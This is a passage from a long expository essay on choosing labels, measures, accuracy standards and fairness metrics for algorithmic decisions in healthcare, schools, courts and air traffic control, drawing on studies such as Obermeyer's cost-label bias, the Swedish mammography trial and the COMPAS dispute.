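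To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced the healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but a better product would not necessarily reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients actually had during the year, which no software could know in advance.

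The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. This table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
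| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. A hospital that compared them by their accuracy on cost would have bought the one trained on cost, which selects the fewest Black patients. Accuracy against a label cannot show that the label is the wrong one. The researchers found the fault because they also had health records, which the tool's makers had not used as the label. An auditor with only the scores and the bills would have concluded that the tool treated both groups alike.

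The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A poor choice of measurement caused this bias, but researchers used other measurements to detect it and to remove most of it in testing.

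Whether cost is the wrong label depends on what the program is for. A hospital that only wanted to predict next year's bills would have no reason to change the label. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs do not reduce costs overall. The programs mainly prevent medical crises, so even a hospital that cared only about money would probably do better to predict avoidable costs.

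Tools in other fields have the same weakness. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that a model may predict re-arrest accurately but crime inaccurately, because arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that all groups commit at about the same rate. They argue that validity has to come before fairness, since it is hard to judge whether a system treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts.

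Some proxies are better supported by evidence. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that estimates the risk that a child will end up in foster care. Researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to later go to hospital with an injury. This supports using foster care placement as a proxy for danger to the child, although the evidence is weaker for neglect, which may never lead to a hospital visit.

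### What researchers measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles. It sorted the measures under 11 principles. Fairness accounted for 46% of them, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The other seven principles, including non-maleficence (doing no harm), shared about 10%.

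Most of the measures cover a single part of a system. Fifty-seven percent cover the model and 43% cover its outputs, with some counted in both groups. Only 25% cover how users interact with the outputs, and 16% cover the data. Very few cover a whole system, and most of those measure energy use or carbon emissions. Measuring parts separately leaves out harms that arise when they interact, such as when users trust an accurate model's advice too much.

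Rismani and colleagues also sorted the measures by type of harm. Only 7% concern systems that work worse for some groups than for others, and 13% concern stereotyping and other demeaning portrayals. They found no measures of violence that technology makes easier, or of cultural, socio-economic or political harm to society.

Many of the measures detect a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A developer can calculate it without knowing whether anyone read those sentences or how they affected the reader. Hazard measures help find faults early, but someone still has to show that the hazard leads to harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures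 had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold.

The percentages are approximate because the reviewers used their own judgement to classify the measures. They stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so the review omits most of the recent tests of language models, which have separate validity problems.

### Incident counts and the denominator problem

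Another approach is to count harms after they happen. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor lists thousands of cases, including car crashes, deepfakes and bad advice from health chatbots. But a count alone does not show how dangerous a technology is. Santoro points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that if reported incidents double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be noticing or reporting more failures, or twice as many systems may be in use.

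To measure how often an AI system causes harm, an investigator needs to divide the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm. Self-driving cars are the easiest case, because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. Hiring is harder because employers do not have to disclose which decisions AI affects. Nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects.

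In medicine, people can also disagree about what the denominator should be. Suppose that in one year a hospital records 10 injuries to patients whose care involved AI. Santoro describes three possible denominators, and with invented figures they give very different rates:

| Denominator | Number in the year | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every output the software produces | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
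| Every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Every patient encounter in which AI plays any part | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A software company would look safest if harm were measured per output, and it could improve its rate by making the software produce more trivial outputs in the background. Harm could instead be measured per occasion when AI can influence a clinician, but most hospitals' records do not identify those occasions. Harm per case involving AI is the easiest to estimate, though it gives a case in which AI handled a minor detail the same weight as one in which it largely determined the diagnosis. Santoro argues that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. Counting outputs directs attention to the software, counting occasions of influence to the clinician who used it, and counting cases to the hospital that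 adopted it.

None of these rates shows that AI caused the injuries. To show that, the hospital would have to compare them with injury rates in similar care without AI, which again requires choosing and estimating a default. An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of patients, so Santoro wants hospitals to break the figures down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. A simple count gives a death the same weight as a bruise unless someone adds a severity scale.

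### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

Governments and companies also use impact assessments, in which an organization reports a system's likely effects so that others can judge the system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that the "impacts" in these reports are proxies for harms, and that the organization building the system and the body judging it have to negotiate categories of impact that both can use.

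Metcalf and colleagues use the environmental impact assessment as their model. An assessor estimates an impact, such as how much pollution a project will add to a river. The harms are the resulting illnesses, inedible crops and loss of a clean place to enjoy. Connecting the impact to the harms takes several kinds of expert. Chemists trace a toxin through the groundwater, clinicians establish what it does to the body, and psychologists study how exposed children learn. Metcalf and colleagues think that people construct impacts, but not that this makes impacts imaginary. They want assessors to keep checking that the impacts correspond closely to the harms.

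Metcalf and colleagues warn that the people who suffer most usually have the least influence over what counts as harm. In 2018, Facebook worked with a consulting firm to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. The assessors followed the standard international lists of rights and reported impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report never mentioned the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, though critics accused Facebook of contributing to it. The assessment and public pressure led Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, but no outside body had the power to demand further changes.

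### Whether a value-laden measure can be objective

Northpointe's documentation called COMPAS's approach "an objective method". Jacobs and Wallach reply that measurement is never objective, because it always involves assumptions. That standard seems too strict, since thermometers also depend on assumptions and most people would call their readings objective. It is harder to decide what to do when the assumptions include value judgements.

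Alexandrova argues in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018) that a measure of this kind can still be objective. She calls an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation a "mixed claim" when the definition of at least one of its terms depends on a value judgement. An example is "long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists variously define well-being as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with life, or flourishing, and choosing among these requires a view about what is good for people. "This software harms patients" is also a mixed claim, because it depends on a view about what patients' interests are.

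Alexandrova identifies two dangers. Researchers may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She proposes three rules:

1. State the value assumptions behind the measure.
2. Check whether the finding holds under the rival definitions. If it does, the disagreement does not affect it.
3. If it does not hold, let the relevant parties deliberate about which definition to use, including the people whom the results will affect.

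Research on money and well-being shows why the second rule matters. A 2010 study found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether a high income improves well-being depends on how well-being is defined. As an example of the third rule, Alexandrova cites the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 to comment on its proposed measures of national well-being. It settled on a mixture that included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education.

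On this view, a measure's objectivity comes from how people choose and examine the values in it. The first rule would have required the hospital to state that it was using cost to measure need. Applying the second would have shown that a different definition of need selects different patients, and the third would have required the hospital to consult those patients.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, objects that none of this requires a new kind of objectivity. Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, he suggests that scientists restate mixed claims as conditionals, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then happiness does not always increase it". The scientist then states the assumption openly without telling anyone to accept it. Peters argues that this already addresses both dangers Alexandrova identifies.

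Alexandrova anticipated the proposal and replies that someone still has to choose which definitions to study. She says value judgements also recur throughout the research, such as when psychologists decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She adds that scientists learn about values from facts. For example, psychologists who know how institutions affect orphans have good reason to think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being, and leaving value judgements to others would waste that knowledge. Peters answers that the philosophers and elected decision-makers who would choose the values should listen to scientists who know more.

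Conditional statements work well for reporting research. The hospital's scores treated Black and White patients alike if need means cost, but not if it means chronic illness. Both statements are true, and people with different values can accept them. But to enrol patients, a hospital has to give the software one label. Peters would leave that choice to decision-makers outside science, while Alexandrova would involve scientists and patients and count a well-run process as part of what makes the measure objective.

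She concedes that public deliberation is expensive and may not succeed. The health-care tool suggests another difficulty, which is that people may be unable to challenge a measure even when its use is public. Actuaries had published an evaluation that relied on cost, and academic researchers had described similar tools. But patients could hardly have challenged the use of cost effectively until someone compared the scores with thousands of medical records, which few people outside the hospital could have obtained.

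## Deciding how much accuracy should matter

Once a hospital or court has chosen a label, the obvious next step is to pick the system whose predictions match it most often. Researchers call how often they match accuracy, though they also use the word loosely for other scores that compare predictions with outcomes. Almost everyone agrees that accuracy matters, but people disagree about whether a high score is enough reason to use a system.

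### The case for accuracy

Many errors directly cause harm. A missed tumour keeps growing, and a mistaken forecast of crime can keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime if released. If two systems lead to the same kinds of action and differ only in how often they are wrong, the more accurate one will usually hurt fewer people.

Defenders of accuracy can also point to a century of studies comparing formulas with experts, which Recht (2025) reviews in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as whether he had held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. He predicted that anyone with at least ten points would keep to his parole. Of the men he expected to succeed, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for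 two prison psychiatrists. Of the men he expected to fail, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. Burgess made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain".

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected a dozen more studies of this kind in a 1954 book. He concluded that when experts and statistical formulas have the same data, the formulas never do worse. Recht summarizes two later reviews, one by William Grove and colleagues and one by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues:

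| Review | Predictions compared | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht argues that formulas beat experts "almost by definition" because of how researchers score their predictions. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Someone who predicts that none will reoffend gets 70 right. An expert who sees only those records cannot tell the 30 from the 70. If he calls 20 prisoners dangerous, he can expect to get 6 of those and 56 of the other 80 right, for a total of 62.

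The same reasoning applies to forecasts that state a probability. A common penalty is the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a share q of the group reoffends, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast for every prisoner in the group is then 30%, the group's own rate. Once the judges decide to score by averages, the best strategy is to count past cases, provided the future resembles the past.

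An expert can beat the formula only by knowing something that the record leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such facts, but replied that somebody should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives this extra information as one possible reason people are still central to most high-stakes predictions. But according to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), psychologists have found that clinicians tend to do worse than the formula even when they have more information.

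The same paper warns against concluding that doctors should simply follow guidelines. The psychologists mostly compared yes-or-no predictions of illness. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how likely the illness is, and someone who is good at yes-or-no predictions can still be bad at estimating that likelihood.

Commercial prediction tools are not always more accurate than people or simple formulas. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple linear formula also did as well as COMPAS, which collects 137 facts about a defendant.

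Errors in a formula are also easier to study than errors in a person's judgement. An auditor can run the formula on thousands of old cases, change one input and run it again. Nobody can do that with a parole officer, who may not know why she decided as she did and may decide the same case differently on another day. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made this argument about discrimination, and it applies just as well to ordinary mistakes.

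### The bail simulation

The best-known estimate of what accuracy could be worth comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. In the simulation, crime by released defendants fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

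These figures were hard to estimate because researchers can observe crimes only by defendants whom judges released. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that is missing from the file, and nobody knows what that person would have done if released. The economists relied partly on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In a working-paper version, they also found signs that judges treat irrelevant details as informative.

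The simulation is evidence that judges' predictions could be much more accurate. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a courtroom, because it assumes that the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that officials may ignore predictions that conflict with their own priorities. The original team made the related point that good predictions have value only if designers are clear about how those predictions connect to decisions and what the decisions are meant to achieve.

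Other critics object to treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem at all. Recht quotes Angelina Wang and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that doing so does not help anyone discover better interventions. A court that ranks defendants by their risk of missing a hearing can still only jail or release them. It might do more good by finding out why people miss hearings.

### A trial that measured accuracy and outcomes

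The evidence for AI in breast screening is much better, because researchers have tested it on the patients it is supposed to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomized trials.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

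The researchers measured how many cancers radiologists caught at screening. They also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive or advanced than the ones found at screening. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

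| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so narrowly. In an interim analysis, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

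Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next round of screening would have caught, and finding those early could help. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause trouble, and finding those would have meant needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The detection rate alone could not have distinguished these possibilities.

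Results from old images do not always hold in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also from 2026, describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54% of cancers, against 44% for the first radiologist to read each image. The team later ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset the system's threshold because the new images differed so much from the old ones.

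### Predictions that make themselves true

In the Swedish trial, more accurate readings led to treatment for more of the women who had cancer. Doctors can also use a prediction to decide whom not to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used this way can harm patients while its scores improve.

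Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients predicted to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken it away from the patients the treatment was helping.

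A hypothetical example shows what happens to the scores. Suppose a hospital initially gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. The model learns these rates and predicts survival for the slow group and death for the fast group. The hospital then stops giving the fast group radiotherapy, and only 20 survive. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group.

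| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| Model's accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks people. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Both measures go up because 20 people died who would otherwise have lived. A hospital that monitored only these measures would conclude that the model had improved.

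Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps every type of patient and doctors give it only to those with a good prognosis, the AUC will never fall after the model comes into use. The model still does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, because some patients lose a treatment that was helping them. In the team's simulations, ordinary treatment effects could raise the AUC by more than 0.1.

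A model's accuracy can also fall because its use is helping patients. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and none of them take preventive drugs. Doctors then start giving the drugs to the first group, which the model rates as high-risk, and that group's risk halves to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25. Because the two groups' risks are now closer together, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Withdrawing the model because of its lower score would remove a tool that prevented 15 heart attacks.

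Checking calibration reveals the radiotherapy problem, because patients with a predicted survival rate of 40% now survive at a rate of 20%. But the heart model also fails the check, because it predicts a 30% risk for people whose risk is now 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each type of patient either the treatment has stayed the same or the change in treatment hasn't affected the outcome. If using the model had changed the outcome for some group, its forecasts for that group would now be wrong.

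They conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. That seems slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy to the slow group, survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 dying people would have avoided the side effects. The proofs also assume that the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

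Real hospitals may find the problem harder to notice, because when they withhold a treatment they can't see whether it would have worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients with a predicted survival rate below 10% a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. The rule might exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be using the machines on them.

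A prediction can also make itself true without changing who lives. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from a patient because a model predicts he will die, and he would have died even with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) argues that such cases still matter morally because the prediction changed how the outcome came about. Beckers and colleagues relied on a similar distinction when they counted patients killed by a drug just before their disease would have killed them.

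### When good predictions bring little benefit

An accurate prediction can also have almost no effect. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that forecasting a student's grades will not raise them unless someone follows up with tutoring, money or other help.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system sorted students well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

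To see whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared students with scores just above and just below the high-risk cut-off. These students were nearly alike, but the department advised schools to prioritize the ones labeled high-risk. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12, so the label may have had no effect.

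The researchers also found that the scores understated everyone's chances of graduating, but most of all those of White students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of around 35% and other students around 60%. A school that worked down the list, starting with the lowest scores, would have reached the White students first, even though the scores were more accurate for everyone else.

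Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to give effective help to students labeled high-risk. The department published an action guide and helped arrange training, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, it did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or keep a systematic record of the help students received. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether the help was ineffective or students never received it.

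Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and local incomes. Each model picked out the 11% of students it rated most at risk. Of the students the first model picked, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those the second picked. The first model was better at finding future dropouts, but both groups contained many students who needed help. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 1,000 students from either group produces about 50 extra graduates.

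That argument assumes that help works equally well in both groups. The researchers saw no sign of large differences, but they could not rule them out with their data. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in good schools. But it allows for remedies that can't be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation rates.

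The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of its more than 500 schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, so knowing a student's school already helps a lot in predicting whether they will drop out. Elsewhere, individual predictions can be worth making. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eviction prevention in which outreach to individually chosen tenants worked much better than outreach to whole neighbourhoods.

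### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spend on a program can improve its predictions or serve more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare the two in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. Their case study is a German employment office that wants to reach the roughly 15% of jobseekers who will be out of work for more than a year. They trained a model on government records and tested it on people who lost their jobs in 2015. Its predictions explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

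With this model, an office that screened 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of the people it was looking for, and one that screened 25% would reach 56%. With a perfect model, screening 10% would reach two thirds of them. But nobody has a perfect model, and the office has to choose between improvements it can buy.

The "prediction-access ratio" compares these improvements. The numerator is how many more of the worst-off an agency reaches by expanding its capacity a little. The denominator is how many more it reaches by improving its predictions by the same amount, measured as the share of variation they explain. If the ratio is 2, expanding capacity is the better choice as long as it costs less than twice as much per percentage point as improving predictions.

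In a simplified mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when three conditions hold: predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than it is trying to find. Most programs probably meet these conditions. The ratio becomes huge when capacity is very small. Better prediction matters most when an agency is choosing almost at random or when its choices are already nearly perfect. The pattern in the German data was roughly the same.

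The team also tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet. It reached 1% to 8% fewer of the target group than the complex model. An office could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to a jobseeker.

These results apply to programs that offer help, because the calculation assumes that a false alarm does no harm. An unnecessary appointment with a job counsellor takes up an afternoon. A court could not apply the same reasoning to jail, since "expanding access" would mean locking up more people to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) abandon a general ranking and provide software that lets agencies make the comparison with their own data. They apply it to German job services and to cash transfers in Ethiopia.

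### Errors of unequal consequence

Accuracy also doesn't measure the consequences of each error. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in air traffic control, where a language model might turn a controller's spoken instruction into structured data. The usual score, F1, combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. It gives every item equal weight, so a wrong runway number can lower a model's score no more than a harmless difference in formatting.

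The researchers asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss each kind of information. They used the answers to set weights of 1.0 for runway, altitude and the aircraft's call sign, 0.4 for radio frequency and 0.2 for the name of the control unit.

A weighted average was not enough, because a model could still make up for a wrong altitude by getting several minor items right. The metric therefore used a geometric average, which multiplies the item scores instead of adding them. If a model misses items that carry a share s of an instruction's total weight, its weighted average is 1 − s, while its geometric score is roughly 0.00001 to the power s.

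| Error | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| "Singapore ground" becomes "Singapore tower" | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Flight level 240 becomes 250 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The constant 0.00001 affects how harsh the score is. With 0.01, the altitude error would score about 0.23. Chang and colleagues report that changing this constant and the weights left the main rankings of models stable, so the choice matters more for deciding whether a model is good enough than for deciding which is best. They also compared the scores with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs. The geometric score correlated with the ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.44 for F1.

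OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested without extra instructions, scoring 0.74 on F1 and 0.54 on the geometric score. Models often dropped conditions such as "after passing RIVER", which specify when a pilot should act. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after passing RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who follows the first may climb into another aircraft's path.

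A second test asked models to judge pilots' readbacks of instructions, some of which contained mistakes. GPT-4o mini distinguished correct readbacks from faulty ones 79% of the time, and Qwen-Plus 78%. An airport choosing by accuracy would have little reason to prefer either. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases, and Qwen-Plus in only 5%. The researchers wrote the faulty readbacks themselves and included far more than controllers would hear in real traffic, so these percentages do not predict how often either model would fail in practice.

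Taking consequences into account did not have to make a model less accurate. Compared with ordinary training, giving critical items extra weight raised a small model's geometric score from 0.52 to 0.69 and its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.77.

### What to measure besides accuracy

Accuracy is a good enough guide for some jobs, such as reading postcodes on envelopes by machine. Reading a postcode doesn't change it, the sorting office knows what to do with the answer, and one misdirected letter is usually about as bad as another. Predictions in hospitals, schools and courts rarely meet all three conditions. These institutions may also have chosen the wrong label, as the hospital did when it used cost to measure need.

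Before relying on a system in such a place, an institution could check several things that accuracy leaves out:

- **Serious errors.** People who do the work should say which mistakes are dangerous, and testers should report those separately.
- **Live cases.** A trial run in which staff do not see the predictions can reveal problems that old data hide, as it did with Google's mammography system.
- **What staff do next.** Someone should record the action that follows each prediction, which Wisconsin did not do.
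- **Cheaper alternatives.** The system should compete with a simple rule and with spending the same money on more places.
- **Outcomes.** The people the system affects should do better with it than without it.

The last check is the hardest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model, then compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is cheaper, but other changes over the same period can also affect outcomes. They also criticize American and European drug regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well medical AI predicts, since a model's accuracy can fall because it is saving lives.

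A defender of accuracy can accept nearly all of this. Every item on the list can be counted, and Meehl insisted on counting how often clinicians' hunches were right. By the same standard, a hospital that adopts a model and believes its patients are better off should test that belief by counting outcomes. The defender only has to stop treating a match between predictions and labels as proof of benefit.

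She can still object that trials are slow and that people suffer from the old method's mistakes while the trials run. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026. Her objection is a strong argument for introducing a system quickly when it gives a second opinion that doctors can easily ignore. It is much weaker when the system takes a treatment away, because the patients who lose it may be the ones who needed it.

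Better measurement alone would not satisfy Recht. He worries that doctors and judges lose their skill when they defer to formulas, and that a rule chosen because it is best on average leaves them no room to consider how a decision will affect one person. A defender of formulas can ask him to name the benefits that the average leaves out, so that someone can measure them. This reply works for lost skill, which researchers can test. It is less convincing to a prisoner who wants the parole board to hear his reasons, since a more accurate forecast would not give him a hearing.

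## Choosing a fairness metric

A prisoner may also want to know whether the forecasts are wrong more often about people like him. He can't learn this from overall accuracy, which combines everyone's errors. A fairness metric separates the results by group, such as race or sex, and requires some rate to be the same in each. Researchers have proposed many of these metrics, and a system usually can't satisfy them all at once.

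### The COMPAS dispute

Most of this research grew out of a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, which gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Its questionnaire does not ask about race. ProPublica got the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, then searched criminal records for new offences within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, wrote in its guide that supervision agencies pay more attention to medium and high scores.

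| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their numbers right, but ProPublica called the tool biased because of the gaps in the two error rates, while Northpointe defended it with the last row.

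ProPublica and Northpointe were looking at the tool from different positions. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway. ProPublica made this point in its answer to Northpointe.

The gap in error rates persists under several checks. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps even at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a flag among people who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the data that had raised the overall base rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting it changes the share of flags that are correct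 but has little effect on the error rates.

### Three kinds of equality

| Metric | What must be equal between groups | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Among flagged people, the share who have the outcome | A flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | People who behave the same way should run the same risk of a mistake |
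| Equal selection rates | The share of the group that the system selects | Groups should receive benefits or burdens in proportion to their size |

COMPAS roughly satisfies the first and fails the other two. It also comes close to satisfying calibration within groups, which is similar to predictive parity but applies to each score instead of to a single cut-off. Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, for every score from 1 to 10.

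Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime. Even a perfect predictor would select groups at different rates if one group actually reoffended more often. In employment, people often use a looser version called the four-fifths rule, which says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

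Selecting the same share of people from each group can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) describes research on a bank that approves the same share of applicants from a richer and a poorer group. Members of the poorer group may get more loans they can't afford, and defaulting leaves them worse off than before.

### Why the metrics conflict

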